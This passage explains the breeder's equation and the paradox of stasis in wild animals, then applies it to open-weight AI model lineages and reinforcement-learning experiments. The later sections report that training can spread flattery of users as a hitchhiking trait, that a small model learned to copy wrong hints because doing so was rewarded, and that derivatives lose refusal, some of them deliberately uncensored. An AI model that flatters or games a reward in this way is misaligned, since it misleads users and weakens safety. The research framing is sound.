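Selection may favour large animals in one year and small ones in the next. If heritability stays constant, the total response over several generations is h² multiplied by the sum of the selection differentials. Suppose the differentials over four generations are 0.30, −0.25, 0.20 and −0.20 standard deviations and h² is 0.4. The total response is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations. A biologist who had measured only the first generation and assumed constant selection would have predicted 4 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.48.

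Selection on the finches of Daphne Major reversed in this way between the 1977 drought and 1984–85. But reversals can explain a failed forecast only if the biologist measured S in unrepresentative years, because an S averaged over the same years as the response already includes them. Pujol and colleagues note that estimates can go wrong if selection changes sign at times or places that nobody sampled.

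Yearly estimates of selection also vary by chance. If relative fitness has a variance of 1 and a biologist measures 50 animals, the standard error of a standardised selection differential is 1/√50, or about 0.14. Estimates of +0.2 in one year and −0.2 in the next would then be unremarkable even if the trait never affected fitness. On Vlieland, selection on clutch size varied between years and areas no more than random differences in breeding success would produce.

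The direction of selection has been constant in some populations. Common lizards that gave birth earlier produced more living young throughout 31 years of monitoring, according to *High thermal plasticity, low heritability and constant directional selection on breeding phenology*. The standardised gradient was only −0.05 and heritability was low, so the breeder's equation would still predict very slow evolution.

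### Stabilising selection around an optimum

Over long periods, the more popular explanation is that selection favours an intermediate value and that this optimum rarely moves far. Let θ be the optimum and let fitness fall away from it as

W = exp[−(z − θ)²/(2ω²)]

where a larger ω means weaker selection. For a normally distributed trait, the selection differential and the response are

S = V_P(θ − z̄)/(ω² + V_P)
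R = h²S = V_A(θ − z̄)/(ω² + V_P)

The distance to the optimum therefore shrinks by a fraction V_A/(ω² + V_P) in each generation. For example, a trait might have V_P = 1, V_A = 0.4 and ω² = 20 when a change in the environment moves its optimum up by two standard deviations. The first response is 0.4 × 2/21 = 0.038 standard deviations, and the population covers half the distance in 36 generations. Extending the first response over 1,000 generations would give a forecast of 38 standard deviations, but the total response in the model cannot exceed the two standard deviations to the optimum.

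Models of this type reproduce a puzzling pattern in vertebrate body size. Suzanne Estes and Stevan Arnold, among others, fitted models of selection towards shifting optima to data from living populations, fossils and comparisons between species. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* summarises the results as showing that evolution can be rapid for a handful of generations, then relatively slow for more than a million years, before bursts of divergence appear. Optima that usually move within narrow limits but occasionally jump would produce this pattern.

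The models do not explain why an optimum should stay within narrow limits for a million years. Hansen and Houle give the example of placental mammals, almost all of which keep their bodies between 37 and 38 °C. It is hard to see why an arctic lemming and an African elephant should have the same optimal body temperature. One proposed answer is that animals seek out conditions that suit them, so what they experience changes little. Hansen and Houle reply that the behaviour would then need explaining, since a preference for a certain habitat would also have to remain optimal.

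Stabilising selection does not resolve the short version of the paradox either. In this model, a population at its optimum has S = 0, so the breeder's equation correctly predicts no change. The field studies are puzzling because S was not zero. Brookfield (2016), in *Why are estimates of the strength and direction of natural selection*, questions whether correlations between traits and fitness adequately measure selection in the wild, and suspects that most populations are close to an equilibrium at which real adaptive change is too slow to observe. This would fit the sheep, in which much of the association between weight and fitness was not inherited.

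### Fly wings

Fruit fly wings have barely changed shape in at least 50 million years, even though they had the genetic variation to change. Hansen and Houle cite laboratory experiments in which selection shifted seven arbitrary measures of wing shape by up to 20 standard deviations in relatively few generations.

In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) looked for selection that could keep wing shape from changing. They let each of about 2,000 flies compete with a rival of the same sex for a mate, counted the offspring, and photographed the wings. Flies with unusual wing shapes had fewer offspring, and the effect was about ten times as strong in males as in females.

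Wing shape probably did not cause the difference. The flies lived in small vials, where flying well hardly matters, and 29 flies that lacked a cross-vein had normal numbers of offspring. Brändén and De Lisle propose that gene variants with large effects on wing shape also damage other traits that do affect fitness. The resulting selection on wing shape is only apparent, but it still keeps the average shape from changing. Because this selection does not depend on flying conditions, it would also help explain why the optimum stays the same.

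They then asked whether selection this strong could explain the small differences among species. In their model, species drift apart by chance while selection pulls each one back. The observed differences fit an effective population size of about 140, with an upper limit near 5,000. Without stabilising selection, the population size would have to be nearly 20 million.

The fit is encouraging but loose. Some estimates for *Drosophila melanogaster* exceed one million. Populations in the model also cover half the distance to the optimum in about 4,000 generations, too fast to preserve the resemblance between related species. Part of the problem may be that Brändén and De Lisle set the rate of return equal to the measured curvature of fitness, whereas in the earlier model with ω² it is that curvature multiplied by V_A. The required population size depends on this choice.

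A trait's average can also stay stable while the genetic inputs to the next forecast change. Mallard, Noble and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence*, kept nematode worms in a constant laboratory environment for 240 generations. The worms' movement did not diverge from that of their ancestors, but the genetic variances and covariances of their movement traits did. Forecasts for these worms based on the ancestral G matrix could therefore be wrong even with a perfect estimate of selection.

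### Skewed traits

Estimates of selection gradients normally assume that the trait is normally distributed, and Pujol and colleagues warn that skew can create false directional selection. Suppose the average laying date is also the best one, and that relative fitness is

w = 1 − k[(z − z̄)² − V_P]

A female that lays ten days early then does as well as one that lays ten days late. The selection differential is

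S = Cov(z, w) = −kE[(z − z̄)³]

This is zero for a symmetrical distribution. But if a few females lay very late, perhaps because they are ill, the cubed deviations have a positive average and S is negative. With a standard deviation of 10 days, a skewness of 1 and k = 0.0005, the average cubed deviation is 1,000 and S is −0.5 days. If h² is 0.2, the breeder's equation predicts that laying will become 0.1 days earlier per generation.

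If the skew comes entirely from the environment and the breeding values are symmetrical, Cov(a, w) is zero and nothing evolves.

In this example, a fairly marked skew produces an S of only 0.05 standard deviations. So skew could explain some false forecasts of a small response, but probably not selection as strong as that on the Soay sheep. It can also bias a forecast in either direction, so it does not explain why forecasts are usually too high.

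### Studies too small to see a response

Many studies could not have detected the predicted response, and one reason is that their estimates of heritability are imprecise. *Mismatch Between Birth Date and Vegetation Phenology Slows the Demography* reports strong selection for early birth in roe deer but no significant heritability of birth date, based on 28 pairs of mothers and daughters. The slope of daughters on mothers was 0.234, with a standard error of 0.13. With only one parent measured, the heritability should be twice the slope, about 0.47 (the article gives 0.127). The 95% interval runs from roughly zero to one, so the data are consistent with both rapid evolution and none.

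Genetic variance in fitness is also hard to estimate in larger studies. In *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022) used 28 years of data on about 6,000 common terns. They estimated that the genetic variance in lifetime fitness was effectively zero, but with high uncertainty. Their simulations showed that the study lacked the power to detect low genetic variance in one of the two components of lifetime fitness.

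Low power can make a true response look like stasis. But low power alone should make estimates scatter around the forecast rather than usually fall below it. The shortfall on Vlieland and the small genetic gain in the Soay sheep suggest that some of the overprediction is real.

### Genetic variance in fitness

If wild populations were generally in stasis because they had stopped adapting, genetic differences should hardly affect fitness. To test this, one can apply the secondary theorem to fitness itself. The trait is then w, and the predicted genetic change per generation is

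Cov(a_w, w) = V_A(w)

where a_w is the breeding value for relative fitness and V_A(w) is its variance. A value of 0.1 means that selection would raise average fitness by 10% in one generation if nothing else changed.

In 2022, biologists who pooled 19 long-term studies of wild birds and mammals reported that additive genetic variance in relative fitness, V_A(w), varied between populations but was often substantial, averaging twice the earlier estimates. They inferred that adaptive evolution is common and rapid.

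Some populations, including the terns, don't fit this conclusion. McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), in *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, found very little such variance in North American red squirrels. Earlier methods may have missed some of the variance because standard models handle very uneven fitness data poorly.

Even a high V_A(w) is compatible with stasis in most of the traits that biologists measure. In units of the trait's genetic standard deviation, the response of any trait is

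R/σ_A = r√V_A(w)

where r is its genetic correlation with fitness. If V_A(w) is 0.1, a trait with a correlation of 0.1 moves by only 0.03 genetic standard deviations per generation. Much of the adaptation may occur in traits that nobody has recorded, such as resistance to a parasite.

The population doesn't have to grow either. If an island has a fixed number of territories, a bird with better genes for winning them gains at a rival's expense, and the next generation faces tougher competition. *The stagnation paradox* describes how adaptation can even reduce the total number of young a population produces when individuals do better by exploiting one another.

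### Red deer that give birth earlier

On Rum, where larger antlers failed to evolve as predicted, the birth dates of red deer calves provide a contrasting case. Between 1972 and 2016 the average birth date moved forward by about 12 days. Females that gave birth earlier had more calves over their lifetimes. The selection differential was −1.37 days per generation and the heritability was 0.17. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* compares several estimates of the change over the 45 years:

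| Change in birth date (days) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder's equation | −1.45 | −3.01 to −0.60 |
| Breeder's equation with calf weight included | −1.41 | −2.70 to 0.11 |
| Trend in predicted breeding values | −2.1 | −4.5 to 0.7 |
| Secondary theorem | −4.9 | −10.6 to −0.7 |
| Observed average | −12.3 | −14.5 to −10.1 |

The equation's forecast was reasonably close to the estimated genetic change, although the observed average changed eight times as much as forecast. If the trend in breeding values is right, genetic change accounts for about a sixth of the observed advance. Warmer autumns, when the deer mate, probably contributed another 1.4 days, and much of the rest remains unexplained.

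The evidence for evolution is good but not conclusive. The probability that the trend in breeding values was zero or in the other direction is 7%, and drift produced an advance at least as large in 9% of simulations. According to the deer study's preprint, which has the same title, the agreement could also be partly a coincidence, for example if selection on an unmeasured trait and drift cancelled each other out.

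Hunting also affects the forecast. Some deer wander out of the study area and are shot. The predicted advance was 2.0 days among females that died naturally and close to zero among those that were shot. A forecast based only on natural deaths would have predicted too large an advance for the whole population.

### Variation within species and divergence between them

Traits that vary more within a species also tend to differ more between species. This long-term pattern, which Brändén and De Lisle report across a range of organisms, may seem hard to reconcile with the poor record of one-generation forecasts. Saito, Tsuboi and Takahashi (2025), in *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships*, found the same positive relationship in fly wings at every level they examined, from differences within one individual to 40 million years of divergence.

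The two results concern different quantities. Forecasting one generation of change requires the direction and strength of selection, and the selection differential S is often misleading in the wild. The comparison between species tests only whether we can predict which traits will diverge most, in either direction, after selection has pushed them back and forth many times.

The model with an optimum shows how this could work. Let λ = V_A/(ω² + V_P), the fraction of the distance that a population covers in one generation. If the optimum jumps at random in every generation, with variance V_θ, the variance among separate populations settles at

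λV_θ/(2 − λ) ≈ ½λV_θ

With V_θ = 4 and the earlier values of ω² and V_P, a trait with V_A = 0.4 ends up with a variance among populations of about 0.038, and halving V_A reduces this to about 0.019. The direction in which a given population moves would be unpredictable, but the trait with more genetic variance would diverge more. If the optimum moved very slowly instead, populations would keep up with it regardless of V_A, and the relationship between V_A and divergence would disappear.

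However, genetic variance may not be the cause. Saito and colleagues found only a modest relationship between standing genetic variation and the divergence of populations. The strongest relationship was between divergence among species and developmental noise, the random differences that arise as a single fly grows. Development may make some shape changes easier than others, whether they come from mutation, the environment or chance. High genetic variance would then be another sign of this developmental flexibility.

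Hansen and Houle argue that heritability is a poor guide to how readily a trait can evolve, because traits with high genetic variance also tend to have high environmental variance. They prefer V_A/z̄², the genetic variance divided by the square of the mean. In a bird with an average clutch of 9 eggs and a V_A of 0.81, this ratio is 0.01, so clutch size would change by 1% per generation if selection on it were as strong as selection on fitness itself.

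### Whether the failures are over-reported

Biologists usually invoke the paradox of stasis after they have seen that a trait did not change. Evans and colleagues warn that this can make the paradox seem more common than it is. A population with strong selection, high heritability and no response makes a more interesting article than one in which the equation correctly predicts almost no change.

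Making forecasts only when estimates of selection are statistically significant can add to the bias. Suppose the true S is 0.10 standard deviations in many populations and each study estimates it with a standard error of 0.10. Only estimates above about 0.20 are significant, and these average 0.25. Forecasts based on them will be about two and a half times too high on average, even if every assumption of the breeder's equation holds.

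Other biases work in the opposite direction. A study that finds no trend and has too few animals to estimate heritability may never be published. Biologists also seek out populations that have obviously adapted. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* lists plants and animals that evolved within 5 to 20 generations in response to toxic metals, new predators, drought or herbicides, but notes that much less is known about adaptation under ordinary conditions. Those cases show that wild populations can respond quickly to strong new selection, but neither they nor the puzzling failures are a random sample.

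A fair count of failures would need a forecast for every suitable trait and population, including those under weak selection, made before anyone looked at the response. The Vlieland study comes closest, because Evans and colleagues used every year outside the selection experiment. Their results suggest that overprediction is real, but that much of it disappears when immigrants are left out. For wild populations in general, the evidence supports the claim that h²S tends to predict too much change, but nobody yet knows how often it fails.

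## Open-weight model families: what is inherited and what is selected

The breeder's equation might also apply to open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone may download and modify. Developers publish many of these models on the website Hugging Face. Forecasting how this population will change would require knowing what a model passes on to the models people make from it, and what leads people to choose it.

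### Parents and derivatives

Developers make derivative models in four main ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples. An adapter is a small add-on module that changes a model's output without changing its original parameters. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, so a merged model has several parents.

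*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face using the tags in which uploaders name a model's parent. IBM's language model granite-3.1 had 18 children, 5 of them fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own, yet the family reached 147 members and five generations. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

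These records date from July 2025. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 models on 28 February 2026, but studied popularity, not parentage. The inheritance rates below therefore describe a population about 70% the size of the one they counted.

The family records also contain errors. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that uploaders don't have to name a parent and that nobody verifies the names they give. Wrongly recorded parents would usually make models look less like their parents than they are, as wrongly assigned fathers did in the finches. Ogawa and colleagues tried to infer parents from the probabilities each model assigns to various training examples. When they had the actual training examples, they correctly identified 74% of the parents in small families they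 had made themselves, compared with about one in six expected from guessing.

### Siblings more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues measured similarity from each model's metadata, the structured description that lists its task, licence, languages and software. They counted the terms in each description, gave rare terms more weight, and treated the results as a vector v. The similarity of models 1 and 2 is then

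v₁·v₂/(|v₁||v₂|)

which is 1 for descriptions with the same terms in the same proportions and 0 for descriptions with no terms in common.

Members of the same family were more alike than models picked at random. However, two fine-tunes of one parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has the trait value z and each of its children has z + δ + ε, where δ is a change that all the children share and ε is a random change with variance σ². The average squared differences are

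parent and child: δ² + σ²
two siblings: 2σ²

Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only if δ² is greater than σ², which means the children must differ from the parent in a consistent direction by more than the standard deviation among the children.

Some of the likeness may be an artefact. Two siblings both carry a tag that names their parent as the source, and the parent has no such tag. Developers who use the same software also publish similar descriptions, because the software writes part of the text. The documentation for about 30% of derivatives contains a phrase such as "automatically generated". Changes in single traits are therefore better evidence of a consistent direction.

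### Transmission bias in licences and tasks

The licence changed on 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models. Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, towards permissive ones. The task label changed on 23% of links, and 95% of those changes fitted a single order. If the changes were random, even the best order would fit little more than half of them. Child models also had fewer languages listed than their parents, often only English, and their documentation was about half as long.

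These are cases of transmission bias, which has its own term in the Price equation but which R = h²S in effect sets to zero. That is usually reasonable for breeding values, but developers who fine-tune models change them on purpose, and many want the same changes.

For a trait that a model either has or lacks, let p be the share of models that have it. Let r be the share of children that keep the trait when their parent has it, and u the share that gain it when their parent lacks it. The change from parents to children is

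Δp = (r − u)S + u(1 − p) − (1 − r)p

The first term is the breeder's equation, because r − u is the regression slope of offspring on parents. The other two terms give the change that would occur if every model had the same number of children.

Suppose 1,000 models each have one child, and half the parents have permissive licences. As in the real data, 15% of the children change licence and 84% of the changes go the same way. Then 126 children move to a permissive licence and 24 move away from one. The permissive share rises from 50% to 60.2%, although S is zero and so the breeder's equation predicts no change. If people also preferred permissive parents, so that S was 0.05, the equation would predict a rise of 3.5 points, but the share would rise by 13.7. These figures cover only the children. The parents stay on the site, so the share among all models would change more slowly.

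However, the study measured metadata, so its rates of 15% and 23% can't be used as estimates of how often behaviour changes. A developer can change a licence by editing one line, without changing the parameters. Training can also transform how a language model answers while its task label remains "text generation".

### Founders and models without parents

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same records to study a trait closer to what models can do, namely whether they are labeled as vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generation models (0.218%) carried this label, compared with 1,005 of 1,526 fine-tunes of vision-language models (65.9%).

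The slope of offspring on parents is 0.659 − 0.002 = 0.657, so the trait appears highly heritable. But some of the labels are wrong. Cebrian found that 14 of 10,487 quantised copies of text models were labelled as vision-language models, although quantising a model cannot give it the ability to read images. Some of the 50 fine-tunes are probably mislabelled too.

Suppose that 5% of models are vision-language models and that people fine-tune all models equally often. With Cebrian's rates, the share among the children is

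0.05 × 0.659 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.035

or 3.5%. Over many generations it would fall to about 0.6%. In the major families of language models, however, the share rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. People may have fine-tuned vision-language models more often than others, but the family records point to another source as well. About 60% of vision-language models had no recorded parent.

Such arrivals affect a forecast in the same way as the immigrant great tits on Vlieland, so the same formula applies, with parentless models in place of immigrants:

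Δp = (1 − m)R + mD

In the example, R is −1.5 points. If 20% of new models have no parent and 30% of those are vision-language models, m is 0.2, D is 30 − 5 = 25 points and the total change is 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 25 = +3.8 points. A forecast based only on parents and offspring would have the wrong sign. More accurate estimates of heritability would not fix this, because m and D depend on what developers decide to build and release. Those decisions are hard to predict even within one family. The first vision-language model followed the first text model by about a month in Google's Gemma family and by about 26 months in GLM, a Chinese family.

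Some of these arrivals may have parents that nobody recorded. Developers often build a vision-language model by attaching an image-reading component to an existing text model. If they don't name the text model, the new model appears to have no parent. The true rate at which text models give rise to vision-language models could then be well above 0.218%, and traits such as writing style could pass through unrecorded links.

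A few founders account for many of the later fine-tunes. Cebrian lists the 15 vision-language models with the most vision-language fine-tunes, and Donut, a model that reads documents, apparently accounts for 28.2% of the links from those 15. Cebrian reports this as a share of all such links, but the 15 shares add up to 100%, so each model's share across all parents must be lower.

Even so, the imbalance makes chance important. If s is each parent's share of the offspring, the effective number of parents is 1/Σs², which is 7.8 for these 15 models. Suppose a trait varies independently among them and has no influence on which ones people fine-tune. Its selection differential will still typically be about

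1/√7.8 = 0.36 standard deviations

above or below zero. Copying also keeps a founder's traits together, because it does not reshuffle parameters as sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. If developers choose a model for its skill with documents, its other habits will spread too, unless fine-tuning changes them. Merging can mix traits from different lineages, but Laufer and colleagues found it considerably rarer than the other methods.

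### Refusal within families

The important traits for safety forecasts are behavioural, such as a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight language models on four sets of prompts, measuring how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.03), so a forecast would have to treat them as separate traits.

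The rates of refusing harmless requests and of giving unsafe answers were both more alike within model families than between them. On one set of prompts, Meta's Llama 2 models refused 6.6% of harmless requests and its Llama 3.1 models refused 8.6%, while Alibaba's Qwen models refused few in any generation. The differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for unsafe answers) because the comparison included only a few generations of each.

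Al Hasan and Biswas use "family" for a developer's successive models, so their result is weak evidence about inheritance. Llama 3.1, for example, is not a fine-tune of Llama 2. The resemblance presumably arises because Meta gives each generation similar safety training, much as nestling flycatchers resemble each other partly because they share a nest. It need not persist when someone else trains the model. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 model, which was fine-tuned from a mathematical Qwen model, gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.16% for a Qwen 2.5 model of similar size. The Qwen model in the test was not the R1 model's direct parent, but the two differed despite their common ancestry.

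Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, came closer to comparing parents with offspring. They tested published derivatives of two small language models on 15 benchmarks and compared each derivative with the version that the original model's developer had trained to follow instructions. Positive numbers in the table are losses, in points out of 100.

| Average loss relative to the instruction-trained model | Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) |
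|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Resisting requests to help with cyber attacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | −2.6 | 20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The evidence that the Llama derivatives lost resistance to harmful requests is weak. One of the eight models is the raw version from which Meta made the instruction-trained model, so it is not a derivative of the instruction-trained model. Without the raw version, the average loss is 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.3. Another model, Aegis-SFT-DPO, has losses close to those of the raw version on most measures, so its maker may have started from the raw version. Leaving it out as well reduces the average to about 1.3 points.

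Individual derivatives differed greatly. In the Qwen group, the change in resistance to harmful requests ranged from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 18.5. Labels were a poor guide to these changes. For example, a Llama derivative from which someone had deliberately removed refusal lost only 1.9 points. The sample is not random, since Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some that developers had made unsafe.

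The calculation used for siblings also works for these scores. The Llama derivatives' resistance to harmful requests changed on average by about half the standard deviation among them, so siblings should differ more from each other than from their parent. All four Qwen derivatives got worse at answering harmless requests, and their average loss was more than twice the standard deviation among them. Transmission bias may therefore be strong for one behaviour and weak for another, and an estimate from one family may not apply to the next.

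Training a language model to reason in writing before it answers may also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports unsafe-answer rates of 54% to 58% for two small reasoning models and 6% to 22% for small Qwen and Llama models trained to follow instructions. These comparisons are not between parent and child models, but among 12 published variants of the model OLMo 3, the instruction-trained variants also had lower unsafe-answer rates than the others.

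Some developers remove refusal on purpose. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. A compressed copy should behave much like its parent, but a fine-tune may not. A single heritability for all derivatives would therefore depend on how many of each kind people published. If 70% of the derivatives were compressed copies with a parent-offspring slope of 1 and the rest were fine-tunes with a slope of 0.5, the pooled slope would be about 0.85, which would be wrong for both kinds.

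### Measures of fitness for models

For a model, the nearest equivalent to an animal's number of offspring is its number of derivatives. This is the natural measure for predicting the next generation of published models. To predict which behaviour users will encounter, downloads are more relevant. Researchers also use likes, which record approval. The choice can change the sign of S, as these invented figures show:

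| Model | Harmful requests refused | Share of downloads | Share of likes | Share of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 60% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 30% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| S, in points | | +18.5 | +1.0 | −18.0 |

The average model refuses 65% of harmful requests. Users mostly download models that refuse more, while developers mostly build on one that refuses less.

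The measures also disagree in the real population. In the July 2025 records, the most downloaded model detected explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that the most downloaded text-generation models are mostly small and not necessarily the most liked. Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads over 30 days and total likes among the 66,909 models with at least two likes. These were 7% of the 967,002 models that were large and old enough to include. The other 93% had fewer than two likes each, so likes contain almost no information about them.

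Downloads are more plentiful but harder to interpret, because software often fetches models automatically. For example, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describe a program that loads an old Meta model whenever its developers run their tests. They counted at most one download per user per day. To estimate real use, they also ran analyses limited to downloads from each model's first year.

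Longpre and colleagues found that, even after the daily limit, 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site, accounted for 49.6% of downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports much greater concentration, with 0.0015% of models taking 95% of downloads, which would be only 30 models on a site with two million. Automatic downloads and different periods may explain some of the gap, but Longpre and colleagues' figure is more reliable because they had the site's complete download history.

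Researchers must also decide whether a download of a derivative counts toward the derivative or its original base model. Longpre and colleagues sometimes use one method and sometimes the other. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads, at 16.4% of the total, was lmstudio-community, which mainly publishes compressed copies of other developers' models. The choice hardly matters for a trait that compression leaves unchanged. But if derivatives refuse less than their base models, counting their downloads toward the base models would overstate how much refusal users choose.

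S may also reflect factors unrelated to a model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer documentation, more code examples and more links to research papers. A well-known company can write good documentation and also attract users through its name, so any trait common in its models will appear to be under positive selection. This resembles an environmental covariance, since a fine-tune by an unknown developer doesn't inherit the company's name or, usually, its documentation.

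Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 31 such features to separate the most downloaded 10% of models from the least downloaded 80%. It ranked a popular model above an unpopular one 86% of the time. That figure usually fell, by 12 to 17 points on average, when they trained the classifier on one kind of model or contributor and tested it on another. An S measured for one part of the site may therefore not hold elsewhere.

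### Whether the most used models perform best

If users chose models for their performance, the best ones should be popular. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak correlation between popularity and performance among 500 models. Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 models from four families on the same 2,500 questions about mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge:

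| Correct answers | Best official model | Average model in the family | Best model in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6% | 58.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3% | 59.9% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6% | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 60.1% | 74.7% |

In every family, some rarely downloaded fine-tune beat the popular models. Part of each lead is luck, because Kahana and colleagues picked the highest scorer from hundreds of models. With 2,500 questions, a score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so luck could explain the 0.8-point lead in Qwen2.5 7B. It cannot explain the 14-point lead in Mistral 7B, or the improvement from a Llama fine-tune that raised the mathematics score from 83.2% to 96.0%.

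Users' downloads favour models that perform well, even though they miss the best ones. The official versions of Qwen2.5 3B receive over 80% of that family's downloads, and the better of them scores 12.8 points above the family's average. The official models' descendants lose much of this advantage, scoring 11 to 18 points lower on average. Some of that loss may come from the test, which cut off answers to multiple-choice questions after about 50 tokens (short pieces of text) and so could penalise a fine-tune that explains its reasoning before answering.

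More than 90% of the outstanding fine-tunes had no documentation of their performance on the tasks they were good at. A user could have found them only by testing hundreds of models, so users had little chance to select for the skills that made these models outstanding.

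## Controlled training experiments: which traits change and which persist

The records of published models reflect both which models people choose as parents and how training changes the offspring. Experiments can separate these effects. They show that training can strengthen a behaviour that the reward does not specify, that a trait can weaken yet persist through ten generations of copying, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse.

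### The Price equation inside one training run

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation describes how this changes a trait. Their individuals are pairs of a question and an answer. The fitness of a pair is

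ω = (probability after the update)/(probability before it)

which averages 1, like relative fitness. If s is a pair's score for some trait and T is the average score, then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The covariance is the selection term. In the transmission term, Δs is the change in the same answer's score. This is zero for any trait that a reader could judge from the text alone, since an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

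Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of these 1.2 times as probable and every other answer 0.95 times as probable. The covariance between flattery and these multipliers is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24%. This can happen even if the update rewards a different trait that flattering answers tend to have. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker. It is the counterpart of a correlated response in livestock.

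The first experiment simulated 512 questions with 16 possible answers each and rewarded only answer quality. A trait more common among good answers spread, and one more common among bad answers became rarer, although neither trait affected the reward.

The population here is one model's answers. If the population were models instead, the same change would be part of the transmission term, because it makes the trained model differ from its parent in a consistent direction.

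### Copying a wrong hint

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options. In all but a control condition, each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested option D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, whether or not that answer matched the hint. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

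To measure how much the model followed hints, the researchers asked 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it and when the hint named another. The difference is 0 if the model ignores hints and 1 if it always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The effect stayed near zero in models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints.

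Copying earned rewards in this task, so it was not a pure hitchhiker. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, and one that copies 50%-accurate hints is right twice as often. The result is therefore closer to direct selection than to a correlated response, even though the scoring program never used the hint. This comparison with guessing also suggests that the threshold depends on the model's ability. A larger model that could do the arithmetic would gain little from hints that are right half the time, and might not learn to copy them.

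The sum of the covariances over all updates matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.033 in every condition, averaged over the three runs. This agreement checks the sampling but does little to explain why the trait changed. When Δs is zero, the covariance equals the change by definition, so error could come only from estimating it with about 1,000 sampled answers at a time. The calculation also needs the updated model, since ω compares probabilities before and after the update, so it summarises a response that has already happened, as a realised heritability does.

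Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe the equation as a way to account for change between checkpoints (saved versions of a model), not as a forecast. A forecast would need a rule for how the covariance changes during training.

### Features inside the model

The next experiment tracked traits that a reader could not see in the answers. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They picked the five features most active in correct answers, the five most active in wrong ones, and five controls with almost no connection to correctness. They then trained a two-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems for 20 updates, changing only the layers after the one they measured. A given answer therefore kept the same feature scores throughout training, so the transmission term was zero.

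Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers less active. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. The features' activity levelled off after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers kept rising. The initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of change well, but extrapolating from the first few updates to all 20 would have overestimated the total change.

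When the researchers repeated the experiment and trained every layer, the way the model represented a given answer could also change. The transmission term then averaged 55% of the size of the observed change for the five features associated with correct answers, but only 2% for the five associated with wrong answers.

Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature's average by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the average fell by about 0.05. This happened in all three runs, and fresh samples confirmed the direction of both effects. Similarly, crowding hid a genetic increase in size in the Lower Lalaja guppies. The feature was more active in correct answers at the start, so a forecast based on that correlation would have wrongly predicted an increase.

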